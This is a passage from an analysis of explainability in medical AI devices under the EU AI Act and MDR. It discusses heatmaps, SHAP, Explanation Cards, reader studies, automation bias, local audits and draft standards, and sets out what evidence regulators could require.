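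A network can be confidently wrong about an image unlike anything in its training data, so its probabilities do not reliably flag unfamiliar images. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) found that uncertainty estimates did not reliably detect unfamiliar patients in tables of medical data either. The result could be different for images, but a manufacturer would have to show this using images from scanners and patients it had deliberately left out of training.

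MASAI planned a simpler safeguard, which was standard double reading for any examination the software failed to score. This happened with 0.7% of the examinations in the AI group. The safeguard covers only failures that the software reports, but a hospital needs the same kind of fallback for any system that abstains.

### Outputs that a reader can check

Clinicians can verify some outputs without knowing how the software produced them. For example, software might outline the heart and the chest on an X-ray, measure their widths as 16 and 29 centimetres, and report a ratio of 0.55. If the heart outline includes part of the diaphragm, the radiologist can see the mistake and correct it. The radiologist has much less to check if the software reports only "Enlarged heart, 83%".

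An outline works best for questions of size or position, rather than for identifying what a shadow is. People who can check an output may also still not check it properly. In the study by Kim and colleagues, false marks swayed the least experienced readers, even though they could examine the blood vessels themselves.

The ward doctor has no image to compare with the sepsis score. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see the new output, so the doctor could check what the score would be if one doubtful measurement were normal. This shows the model's real behaviour, unlike a list of how much each measurement contributed to the score. But the evidence they mention is that people who can interact with an algorithm become more willing to accept its predictions, and this doesn't show that they get better at rejecting wrong ones.

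### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

A radiologist who reads the X-ray first forms an opinion without the software's influence. In the MASAI trial, radiologists read the images before seeing the software's marks but after seeing its risk score, so the trial can't show how much reading first contributed to the results.

The experiment with 220 physicians showed that looking first is not enough by itself. A stricter procedure would require the radiologist to record a finding before seeing the software's. The radiologist would then have to revise the finding deliberately, and the hospital would have a record of every case in which the software changed a diagnosis. This would take longer, and it isn't possible when the software is used to choose which images the radiologist reads first.

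### Local audit

All of these measures concern the output for one patient. A radiologist who handles each case sensibly may still not notice that the software has become slightly less accurate since the scanner was replaced, because a few extra errors a month look like bad luck. To detect the change, the hospital has to audit the software by comparing its outputs with later diagnoses.

The main obstacle is having too few confirmed cases. If the software detected 22 of a hospital's last 25 confirmed cases of pneumonia, its measured sensitivity is 88%, but its true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 70% to 96%. With 352 out of 400, the range narrows to about 84–91%. Small hospitals would have to pool their results, ideally with others that use the same scanner and the same version of the software. Hospitals also need to follow up patients whom the software cleared. Otherwise they will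 not count the cases that both the software and the radiologist missed.

Problems take even longer to detect in breast screening. At the rates in the MASAI trial, a clinic that screens 10,000 women would expect about 16 interval cancers over two years, and a rise to 22 could be due to chance.

A hospital can detect problems before diagnoses come in by monitoring the scores. In MASAI, 7.2% of examinations received a score of 10. If that share jumped to 12% in the month after a software update, something would probably have changed, and the hospital could investigate before relying on the scores again. It could also track how often each radiologist overrules the software. If a radiologist never does, the software may be excellent, or the radiologist may have stopped checking it.

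An audit finds errors too late to help the patients affected, so it can't replace a radiologist who reads the X-ray. But under some new procedures, no radiologist reads it. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* describes a Spanish trial, AITIC, in which the company's software classified some examinations as low-risk and no radiologist read them. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, "without negative clinical implications" according to the company, which sells the software. Under this procedure, nobody can overrule an individual low-risk result, even if the software explains it. Oversight then means checking the outcomes of many patients and being prepared to switch the software off.

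England has begun a much larger trial of AI in breast screening, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

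## Can a manufacturer comply with an explanation nobody has validated?

A manufacturer can probably comply using an unvalidated explanation, provided it doesn't rely on the explanation for anything. If it tells a notified body or its customers that a heatmap helps radiologists catch errors, it needs evidence for that claim.

The manufacturer could sell the pneumonia software without a heatmap, with a heatmap and a warning about its limits, or with the heatmap as the radiologist's main way of checking the result. It would have to prove different things for each product, even if all three used the same network. This comparison assumes that Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act will apply in full to medical devices from August 2028, which the pending bill on device law could prevent.

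### Selling the software without a heatmap

This version shows "pneumonia, 83%" and lets the radiologist enter a different diagnosis. The instructions state how accurate the software was for different groups of patients, whether its probabilities are calibrated, and when it is less reliable.

The product can meet Article 13 if that Article requires only as much explanation as the radiologist needs, which is the more convincing reading. It meets Article 15's duty to declare accuracy if the accuracy figures are correct. The override control satisfies the part of Article 14 about disregarding or reversing an output.

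It is doubtful whether the manufacturer meets its duty to enable the radiologist to interpret the output correctly. In its technical file, it has to justify not providing a tool for this. It could argue that the radiologist has the X-ray, that heatmaps have rarely helped clinicians notice errors, and that radiologists in the MASAI trial often overruled software that gave no explanation. But that software marked suspicious places on the image, and a single probability for the whole chest gives the radiologist much less to check.

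A notified body might object to the missing heatmap, since the MDCG expects manufacturers to provide interpretation tools. Its guidance isn't binding, but under Annex IX of the MDR a notified body examining a device's documentation may require further tests or evidence. It could sensibly ask for calibration results from hospitals like those that will buy the software, and for a reader study with separate results for the cases the software got wrong. Even without a heatmap, the manufacturer must still show that radiologists can oversee the software.

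This choice would be much harder to defend for the sepsis score, because the ward doctor has no X-ray to fall back on.

### Adding a heatmap and a warning

An honest warning is hard to write. A manufacturer that writes "The red area shows which part of the X-ray led to the result" is claiming that the heatmap is faithful. It could more carefully write, "The software calculates the red area from the network's internal values. The area is coarse, and we have not tested whether the network relied on it." But a radiologist who read this might question why the software displays the red area.

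The careful wording helps the manufacturer meet Article 13, which requires correct and clear instructions. Article 14 and the MDR are harder to satisfy. If radiologists misunderstand the patch, the manual has not enabled them to interpret the output correctly, as Article 14 requires. The MDR treats warnings as the last resort, after safer design. The obvious safer design is to remove the heatmap, or to hide it until the radiologist has recorded a finding.

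How much this matters depends on how much harm the heatmap does when radiologists ignore the warning. In the experiments so far, heatmaps have seldom made clinicians much worse at catching errors, so a notified body could reasonably accept this version. It would have more reason to object to short written explanations, which made people more likely to accept wrong findings.

In either case, it could ask the manufacturer to run a usability test in which radiologists say what they think the explanation means, and to show the warning on the screen as well as in the manual. It could also ask what the heatmap is for, because the MDR requires manufacturers to weigh a device's risks against its benefits, and this manufacturer has not shown that the heatmap has a benefit.

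### Relying on the heatmap for oversight

In the third version, the manufacturer lists the heatmap in its risk file as the safeguard against false results and instructs radiologists to check every finding against it. The manufacturer is now claiming that the heatmap reflects what the network relied on, and that radiologists who see it reject more of the wrong outputs.

Suppose the software is wrong for 100 of every 1,000 patients, and the manufacturer assumes in its risk file that radiologists with the heatmap will catch 60 of these errors. The manufacturer then expects 40 errors to affect patients. If radiologists actually catch only 30, then 70 will affect patients. The software's own accuracy is 90% in both cases, so the accuracy figure in the instructions would not reveal the mistaken assumption.

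Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. An untested heatmap might make this possible, but the manufacturer, which has to demonstrate compliance, wouldn't know whether it did. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily address this kind of requirement.

A notified body could ask the manufacturer to test the heatmap on the network it is selling and to run a reader study in which some radiologists see the output without the heatmap. Published studies would be a poor substitute because most found that heatmaps did not reliably help.

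Article 7 of the MDR, which prohibits misleading claims, matters most for this version. It applies to names and pictures as well as text, and it prohibits omitting a likely risk or suggesting uses outside the stated intended purpose.

A manufacturer breaks this rule if its brochure says "verify every finding with our heatmap" and radiologists can't do so. An example heatmap with a red patch neatly covering an opacity could also mislead if the manufacturer chose it from hundreds of less impressive ones. Because of the ban on suggesting other uses, a manufacturer can't describe the heatmap to the notified body as "for information only" and then let its sales staff present it as a safety check.

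Because the Article covers anything that "may" mislead, an authority doesn't have to find a radiologist who was misled. But it would probably still have to show that the claim was false. Certification is a better opportunity to challenge the claim, because the manufacturer then has to support it. This works only if the product is in the sample whose documentation the notified body examines.

### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

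A manufacturer might hope to cite an expert rating instead of running its own tests. Sovrano and colleagues scored ten explanation methods against the duties in the AI Act by deciding which properties each duty requires of an explanation and combining these requirements with their 1-to-5 ratings of the methods.

For Articles 13 and 14, they counted faithfulness and robustness. An explanation is robust if it stays much the same when the input changes slightly, and if it is hard to manipulate. SHAP's faithfulness score has three parts. It received 5 for leaving out irrelevant features, 5 for including the relevant ones and 3 for covering the model's full rationale. Dividing by 5 gives 1, 1 and 0.6. Including the relevant features has full weight because Sovrano and colleagues consider it mandatory, while the other two parts have a weight of 0.75:

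$$\frac{0.75\times 1+1\times 1+0.75\times 0.6}{0.75+1+0.75}=0.88$$

SHAP's robustness score is 0.80, so its overall score is the average, 0.84.

| Duty | What counts | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Faithfulness, robustness | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | The same, plus detail | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 |
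| Explanation to an affected person (Article 86) | The same, plus brevity | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |

RuleSHAP approximates a model with a set of rules, using SHAP to make them more faithful. Partial dependence plots (PDP) show how the model's average output changes with one feature. Anchors finds short if-then rules that nearly always hold for similar cases.

The study is useful for deciding which methods to try first, but Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores do not prove compliance. The scoring has no pass mark, and a method's strengths can offset a serious weakness. For example, a method called CEM got the lowest possible rating for stability, which they treat as mandatory, but its overall score for Articles 13 and 14 works out to 0.64, almost level with PDP.

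The rankings did not change when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2. The ratings matter more. If SHAP had been rated 3 instead of 5 on both including relevant features and leaving out irrelevant ones, its overall score would have been 0.70, the same as RuleSHAP's.

The pneumonia manufacturer can't cite the study, because the study covers only methods that work with any type of model. Grad-CAM needs a network's internal values, so the study has no score for it.

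### Explanation Cards

A doctor also can't tell from a high average score for SHAP whether to trust the list of contributions for a particular patient. Günther and colleagues propose Explanation Cards to address this. Each explanation comes with a card stating which conclusions the user can and can't draw from it.

One medical example is a model that predicts chronic heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, the SHAP value for age is −0.22. A doctor who also sees that older patients have higher SHAP values for age may wrongly conclude that the predicted risk rises with age. In one case, when researchers raised a patient's age and kept everything else the same, the predicted risk fell, even though the SHAP values for age among similar patients rose. This can happen because the contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, may also depend on age.

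To make a card, the software finds the 50 most similar patients and plots their SHAP values for age. It then changes each patient's age, reruns the model, and draws dotted lines around the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the plot as a fair description of how the model responds to age if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart.

Günther and colleagues also prove how far such a reading could be wrong in a group of similar patients. Let $d$ be the number of features, and suppose that $\varepsilon$ is the most that any SHAP value varies, on average, for reasons other than its own feature (measured as a variance). A simple sum of separate effects then reproduces the model's output with a typical error of at most

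$$d\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

If each SHAP value typically varies by 1 percentage point for other reasons, the limit is 10 points for a model with ten features. For a sepsis score with forty measurements, it is 40 points, which guarantees very little. These limits describe the worst case. The dotted lines are more informative because they come from running the model.

The cards fit Article 13 well, which requires providers to supply, where applicable, the information that deployers need to interpret the output. They also make the manufacturer, rather than the doctor, responsible for working out what an explanation means. A card is better than a standard warning because it can distinguish reliable explanations from unreliable ones. Doctors will soon stop reading a warning that is the same for every patient.

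But nobody has yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstandings. A full card has a plot for every feature, and a ward doctor is unlikely to study forty plots before treating a patient with suspected sepsis. Günther and colleagues designed the cards for tables of data, so the pneumonia manufacturer would have to develop its own version for heatmaps.

### The manufacturer chooses the explanation

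Manufacturers choose the explanation method and its settings, and these choices can change what a clinician sees. Suppose a risk score adds half a point for each year of age and half a point for each heartbeat per minute, and the patient is 80 with a heart rate of 110.

| Comparison group | Average age | Average heart rate | Points for age | Points for heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | 40 | 70 | +20 | +20 |
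| Other patients on the ward | 78 | 90 | +1 | +10 |

Both explanations are correct SHAP values for the same patient and model. A manufacturer facing complaints that its software gives old people needlessly high scores would have an obvious reason to prefer the second comparison.

Manufacturers have similar room for choice with heatmaps. Suppose the brightest part of a map is over a shadow in the lung, and the metal token in the corner is a quarter as bright. The radiologist sees both if the software colours everything above 20% of the maximum brightness, but only the shadow if the threshold is 30%. The manufacturer may have chosen the higher threshold just to make the picture look tidier.

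*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this freedom makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. If a bank refuses a loan and the applicant suspects discrimination, the bank can pick an explanation that is hard to challenge, and the applicant can't tell that it did so. The paper treats medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree". A company that makes skin cancer detection software, for example, will work closely with doctors and want its explanations to help them.

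Manufacturers and doctors may have the same interests while a product is being designed, but their interests can diverge later. After a missed diagnosis, the manufacturer would benefit from an explanation suggesting that the radiologist should have noticed the error. Even a well-meaning manufacturer may try several explanation methods and keep the one that radiologists like best, which selects for plausibility.

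Bordt and colleagues doubt that testing explanations would solve the problem. They argue that an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the model's decisions, and would usually do better to test the decisions directly. This is convincing for an auditor checking whether a model discriminates, but less so for the pneumonia software, because radiologists act on the heatmap itself, and tests of the network's accuracy can't show how the heatmap affects them.

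### Contesting a decision

Leonelli goes further and argues that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of supporting a challenge to a decision. To contest a decision properly, a person has to find and dispute a specific step in the reasoning. In Leonelli's view, someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing only an approximation produced by a separate procedure. Leonelli thinks the AI Act implicitly requires decisions to be contestable in this stronger sense.

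This claim is too strong to apply to all post-hoc methods. If a nurse types a temperature of 41 °C instead of 37 °C, and the explanation of the patient's risk score lists temperature as the largest contribution, the doctor can notice the mistake, correct it and run the model again. The explanation helps the doctor challenge the result even though it doesn't describe the model's reasoning step by step. A counterfactual explanation is also a claim about the model itself, because people can test it by running the model on the changed data.

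Contesting a medical decision does not always require access to the model's reasoning. A radiologist can reject a model's output of "pneumonia, 83%" because an X-ray from two years ago shows the same scar. Article 14 requires that the radiologist be able to disregard or reverse the output, but does not mention disputing a step in the calculation.

Leonelli's argument is stronger for heatmaps, because a red patch contains no statement such as "this shadow is new" that the radiologist could dispute.

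Leonelli's alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, which experts draw up in advance. A language model extracts the facts of a case from text, and the Bayesian network does the reasoning, so a person can object to a particular link. Leonelli illustrates this with an application for welfare benefits and acknowledges that translating text into the network's variables is still unsolved. For X-rays, another model, probably a black box, would have to turn the image into a finding such as "opacity in the right lower lobe". A doctor could then contest the reasoning that followed the finding, but would know no more than before about how the software arrived at it.

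### What experts expect companies to do

Regulators could settle much of this by specifying what counts as an adequate explanation. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight legal, compliance and technical experts, who complained that the AI Act does not specify this. Several expected companies to respond with superficial explanations that satisfy vague requirements without helping anyone. One said common tools such as SHAP are too technical for most users. The experts' suggestions included sector-specific rules and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test ways of complying under supervision.

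The researchers contacted 50 people. Eight agreed to be interviewed, and none of them worked for a hospital, a notified body or a medical device manufacturer. The interviews took place between December 2024 and March 2025, long before the duties apply, so they show what some informed people expect rather than how companies behave. Still, the prediction is plausible for medical devices, because an untested heatmap is easy to add.

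### Will technical standards set a test?

The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards on transparency and human oversight, among other subjects. The standards on these two subjects were still under development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published its own guidelines on human oversight.

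The human oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, is the more promising for medical devices. Its table of contents, which appears in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute, includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias". If the final standard requires such a test, it would go beyond the awareness that Article 14 requires and come close to what Laux and Ruschemeier proposed.

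The draft also has a clause on interpretation tools, but no heading mentions their accuracy. The clauses on both subjects start on the same page of the roughly 30-page document, and each is less than a page long, so they are unlikely to set out a detailed test of either.

DIN accepted comments on the draft until 7 October 2026. Under a temporary fast-track procedure announced by CEN and CENELEC (2025), a draft that receives a positive response at this stage can skip the final vote. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. The standard is therefore more likely to be ready before August 2028, but a comment asking for a test of explanation quality might not affect the first version.

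The transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, was still a draft in November 2026, according to VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as not specific to any sector. A standard that must cover both recruitment software and X-ray software is unlikely to specify how to test a heatmap.

One standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286, is further along. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced in October that the EU's Official Journal had listed it. The standard covers a provider's quality management procedures, not the quality of its explanations.

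ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification on explainability published in 2025, gives guidance on choosing methods but sets no threshold that an individual explanation must meet. It is also not a harmonised European standard, so a manufacturer that follows it gains no legal presumption of complying with the AI Act.

People outside the standards bodies have limited influence on the EU's AI standards. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has called for more openness about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). DIN charges at least €105.20 for access to the draft standard on human oversight.

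If the final European standards require interpretation tools but do not require tests of their accuracy, a manufacturer could supply an untested heatmap and still be presumed compliant. A notified body would then find it harder to ask for more evidence.

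## What evidence should regulators require for explanations?

Regulators can ask for evidence about explanations without waiting for the AI Act's technical standards. A notified body can already require a manufacturer to support its claims. Under Article 9 of the MDR, the Commission can also adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements for areas where standards are missing or inadequate. Deciding which evidence to ask for is harder. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that researchers should match an evaluation to the claim they are making, and the same rule suits medical devices.

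A manufacturer that displays a red patch on an X-ray could be making any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Part of the clinical evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| "This region influenced the output" | Faithfulness test | Technical performance |
| "This region shows disease" | Localisation test | Valid clinical association and clinical performance |
| "This display helps readers reject wrong output" | Reader study | Clinical performance with the intended users |

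MDCG 2020-1 doesn't prescribe these tests, but they fit its categories fairly well. Valid clinical association matters mainly for the claim about disease. A heatmap that highlights the metal token can be faithful to the model even though nobody thinks the token is related to pneumonia.

Passing one test is poor evidence that an explanation will pass the others. For example, radiologists may accept a model's wrong outputs even when the heatmap is faithful and well placed.

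Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish evaluations by how closely they resemble real use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. In human-grounded evaluation, people (often lay people) do a simplified task. Functionally-grounded evaluation, which includes tests of faithfulness and localisation, uses a formal measure instead of people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the kind of explanation being measured. Nobody has done this convincingly for heatmaps, so regulators shouldn't accept a manufacturer's good faithfulness score as proof that radiologists will make better decisions.

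### Did the region influence the output?

Measures of faithfulness can disagree, so if regulators ask only for "a faithfulness score", a manufacturer could submit whichever one looks best. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that whoever picks a test needs to justify the choice.

It would be safer to require several tests. The weight test, which scrambles the network's weights to see whether the heatmap changes, is a sensible start because it takes little compute and the manufacturer can run it on the network it sells. If the heatmap doesn't change, the manufacturer has to drop the claim that it explains the network's output.

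Next, the manufacturer could plant a feature in the images and check whether the heatmap highlights it. This requires training two copies of the network. In the training images for the first copy, a small marker appears on nearly every pneumonia film, so the network learns to rely on it. For the second copy, the marker appears equally often on films with and without pneumonia, so it is useless for prediction. The manufacturer confirms the difference by removing the marker and checking how each copy's scores change, then generates heatmaps for 200 marked films with each copy. If the heatmaps highlighted the marker in 180 films for the first copy and 30 for the second, the method would have missed a real influence 10% of the time and reported a false one 15% of the time.

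The manufacturer should repeat this test with signals that are hard to see, because the methods that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested failed on such signals. A slight blur across the whole film has no location, so no heatmap could point to it. The manufacturer would have to state that limit in the instructions.

Tests with planted features use specially trained copies of the model, so the manufacturer also needs to run a deletion test on the product itself. In this test, the manufacturer replaces the highlighted region with something realistic, such as normal lung from another X-ray, and checks whether this changes the score more than replacing another region of the same size. *Before the Clinic* (2025) recommends deletion tests, sanity checks, and a check that nearly identical patients get similar explanations.

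Even a deletion test needs rules for interpreting the result. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by four FDA staff members, proposes a framework for testing explanations in medical devices and tries it on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contain a lesion at a known position. The paper gives one mammogram as an example of high fidelity (its word for faithfulness) because removing the brightest region changed the heatmap a great deal. But the network's prediction stayed the same. The unchanged prediction could equally mean that the region hadn't mattered or that the rest of the image was enough to produce the same prediction. A manufacturer should therefore have to state in advance which change it is measuring and how large a change counts as a pass.

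### Should an explanation look right before anyone tests whether it is faithful?

Lago and colleagues would test an explanation for consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and finally usefulness to clinicians. An explanation that fails one test need not go on to the next. In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) put fidelity, which they call truthfulness, before plausibility.

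Jin and colleagues' order is better for oversight, as the pneumonia software shows. Under the FDA staff's order, a developer could discard a heatmap as implausible because it highlights the metal token, before discovering that the heatmap was correct. Lago and colleagues describe almost this case themselves, and say that developers should evaluate plausibility and fidelity independently, which is hard to reconcile with using plausibility as a filter. Jin and colleagues also warn that choosing a method for its plausibility can produce explanations that look sensible when the AI is wrong.

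Jin and colleagues also assess explanations for what they call informative plausibility. Clinicians judge an output partly by whether its explanation makes sense, so explanations should look reasonable when the AI is right and unreasonable when it is wrong. A developer can test this on stored cases by checking whether explanations are more plausible when the AI's decisions are better. The researchers tested 16 common heatmap methods on two imaging tasks. The methods were easy to understand and mostly fast enough, but they failed on both truthfulness and informative plausibility, and the researchers concluded that they were unfit for clinical use.

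The plausibility of an explanation can correlate with the correctness of the output too weakly to be useful. For example, radiologists might find the heatmap plausible for 75% of correct outputs and 60% of incorrect ones. If the software is 95% accurate, it would give 950 correct outputs and 50 incorrect ones for 1,000 patients. A radiologist who rejected every output with an implausible heatmap would catch 20 errors but also reject nearly 240 correct results. Regulators should ask for both percentages, because a statement that plausibility is "significantly associated" with accuracy doesn't show how weak the association is.

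Manufacturers will tune their products to any test they can see in advance. A notified body could limit this by keeping its planted features secret and changing them between products. It could also require the manufacturer to register the explanation method, the colour threshold and the measures before testing, and to report every result afterwards. Some tuning would be welcome, since a method that finds unfamiliar planted features more often has probably improved.

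### Does the region show disease?

For a localisation test, radiologists who haven't seen the heatmaps outline the disease on each film, and the manufacturer compares the outlines with the heatmaps exactly as users will see them. The test also needs a baseline, such as a fixed overlay on the lower lungs. If the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the outline on 120 of 200 pneumonia films, its hit rate is 60%. If the fixed overlay would have hit 100 of them, most of that 60% reflects where pneumonia usually appears. The baseline matters because most heatmap methods in the experiment by Arun and colleagues did no better than an average of other patients' marks.

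Results for each finding matter more than an average, because a display that locates large opacities well may be useless for small nodules.

Such tests usually include only films with disease, but a radiologist sees heatmaps on false alarms too. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the software raised 178 alerts, of which 88 were correct. Even if the red patch covered the pneumonia in all 88, the other 90 patients had no pneumonia for it to cover. The claim "This region shows disease" would then be true for 49% of the alerts. A manufacturer that makes this claim should publish that percentage alongside the hit rate.

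The display should also stay stable when nothing important has changed. Lago and colleagues lowered the radiation dose in their synthetic mammograms and rotated the images by up to 50 degrees. The heatmaps changed noticeably, although the network's accuracy was stable. A 50-degree rotation is a large change, but hospitals do vary the dose. Synthetic images were useful because the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. A manufacturer would still have to repeat the test on real mammograms, where lesions are more varied and their outlines less certain.

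### Does the display help readers reject wrong output?

Only a reader study can support this claim. Several groups of clinicians, assigned at random, read the same films in different versions:

- no AI, which shows how well they do unaided;
- AI alone, such as "pneumonia, 83%";
- AI with the explanation;
- AI with a sham explanation.

The test of an explanation is the comparison between AI alone and AI with the explanation. Lago and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, in which users do the task with and without the explanation.

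A sham explanation works like a placebo. For a heatmap, researchers could show the map from another patient who received the same output and a similar score. It would look like a real heatmap but have no connection with the film on the screen. If readers reject 50% of wrong outputs with AI alone, 58% with the real heatmap and 57% with the sham, the heatmap's content has probably contributed little. The readers may just have looked at the film again, and a message asking them to do so might work as well. Researchers should use shams only in studies of stored films, where they can't harm a patient.

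Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend explanations produced by people as another baseline. If clinicians still accept wrong outputs when a radiologist has drawn the best possible explanation by hand, a better heatmap algorithm is unlikely to solve the problem. This comparison is worth running once for each type of explanation, rather than for each product.

Readers should record a first decision before they see the AI's output and a final decision afterwards. The two together show what the AI changed:

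| First decision | AI output | Final decision | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reader resisted the error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI misled the reader |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The reader might have made the error anyway |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI corrected the reader |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The explanation may have put the reader off |

But committing to an answer before seeing the product's output may make people more resistant to bad advice. If the product normally shows its output immediately, some readers in the study should see it immediately too. Researchers can record those readers' unaided decisions in a separate session some weeks earlier.

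The readers in a study should be the people named in the instructions for use. If emergency doctors will use the software at night, a study of chest radiologists in a quiet room is not enough. Study readers should get the same training as ordinary customers and read at the pace of a normal worklist, because a heatmap that helps a reader with five minutes may not help one with forty seconds.

Reading time is also an outcome worth measuring. Lago and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took 140% longer with an elaborate graph explanation than with an ordinary heatmap.

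### What the study should measure

The two main measures are the share of wrong outputs that readers reject and the share of correct outputs that they reject. A manufacturer that reports only the first can make a display look good by making readers suspicious of every output.

For a yes-or-no output, let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong outputs that readers reject, and $o$ the share of right outputs that they overrule. The share of final decisions that are wrong is

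$$e(1-c)+(1-e)\,o$$

Here is a hypothetical result for software that is 95% accurate, scaled to 1,000 patients:

| | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 25 of 50 (50%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Right outputs overruled | 19 of 950 (2%) | 38 of 950 (4%) |
| Wrong final decisions | 44 | 58 |

The heatmap helps readers catch five more errors, but they make 19 new ones by overruling correct outputs. To avoid a net increase in errors, the share of correct outputs overruled could rise only from 2% to about 2.5%, and this margin shrinks as the software becomes more accurate.

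Errors are seldom equally serious. A missed pneumonia can kill, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary course of antibiotics. The study should therefore report missed disease and false alarms separately instead of giving a single error count, and the manufacturer should say before it starts how many extra false alarms would be acceptable for each case of disease caught.

Regulators should not treat clinicians' trust in an AI system as evidence that its explanations work. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of an expert group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. In the group's pilot study, clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy rose when they saw explanations of individual predictions, but the group regarded over-reliance as a safety concern. Higher trust is good for patients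 when the AI's output is right and bad when it is wrong, and a single trust score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### How many errors does a study need?

Accurate software makes few errors, so it is hard to study how people respond to them. If a device is 95% accurate, a reader who reviews 400 cases will see about 20 wrong outputs. If the reader catches 12 of them, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%. The reader could be someone who misses most errors or someone who catches more than three quarters of them. With 200 errors and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%.

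Comparing two versions takes more readings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, a study needs about 390 readings of wrong outputs in each version, assuming every reading is independent. In practice, readings by the same person are often correlated, because a cautious reader tends to be cautious throughout. If 20 readers each see one version with 20 wrong outputs, and the correlation within each reader is only 0.05, their 400 readings are worth about 205 independent ones. Adding readers therefore helps more than giving each reader more X-rays. The error cases should also vary, or the result may depend on a handful of unusual X-rays.

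Studies have to add cases where the AI is wrong because waiting for them to occur naturally would take too long. At the natural 5% error rate, a study would need 8,000 readings to include 400 of wrong outputs. At two minutes a film, that would take about 267 hours for each version. If a quarter of the films had wrong outputs, 1,600 readings would be enough and would take about 53 hours.

The errors should be ones the product actually made. The manufacturer could run the software on 4,000 films with confirmed diagnoses, collect the 200 or so errors, and draw from them at random. If staff picked the errors by hand, they might choose obvious ones that any radiologist would catch. Invented errors may not resemble the ones the software makes.

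Even when a study is enriched with extra errors, researchers can measure rejection separately for wrong and right outputs, then combine the two at the real error rate with the formula above. But the extra errors also change how readers behave. A radiologist who sees an error in every fourth film soon stops trusting the software, and will probably catch more errors than one who sees an error in every twentieth. The study would then overestimate how well people oversee the product. Telling readers that the software is 95% accurate would restore some of their trust, but it would be misleading in that session and would need ethical approval and an explanation afterwards.

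A reasonable compromise is to use the enriched set for the main comparison and have a smaller group read films at the natural error rate. The smaller group can't give a precise figure, but a large gap between the two groups' results would be a reason to treat the main result with caution.

### From stored films to patients

A good reader study may not predict what happens in a hospital. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, point out that in live ultrasound the operator chooses which images the AI receives, whereas a reader study fixes them in advance. They also distinguish simulated benefits from observed ones. One thyroid study estimated how many biopsies its model could avoid, but did not test the estimate by changing patients' care.

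Ud Din and colleagues classified only four of the 51 studies they reviewed as evaluations in real or nearly real clinical work. They want explicit guidance on when each kind of evidence is enough. They suggest surveys for early design, reader studies that measure diagnostic accuracy for the stage before deployment, and real-world trials for regulatory approval.

Requiring a live trial of every explanation would be excessive. A heatmap that the manufacturer offers only as a rough indication of location doesn't justify one. A trial is much easier to justify if a hospital would use the explanation to replace another safeguard, such as a second reader. For products in between, a small live evaluation could check whether clinicians open the explanation and how often they change their minds. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical evaluations of AI decision support, suits this stage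 and covers how users and the system work together as well as accuracy. Following it doesn't show that an explanation is useful, because it only sets out what researchers should report.

### How the published proposals compare

| Proposal | Faithfulness | Plausibility or localisation | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Formal measures, as a stand-in for human experiments | The same | Experiments with real users and tasks are the strongest evidence |
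| Jin and colleagues | Must come before plausibility | Should differ between right and wrong outputs | Clinicians help choose the form of explanation |
| Lago and colleagues | Tested third | Tested second | Tested last, by clinicians |
| DECIDE-AI | No specific test | No specific test | Reported from early live use |

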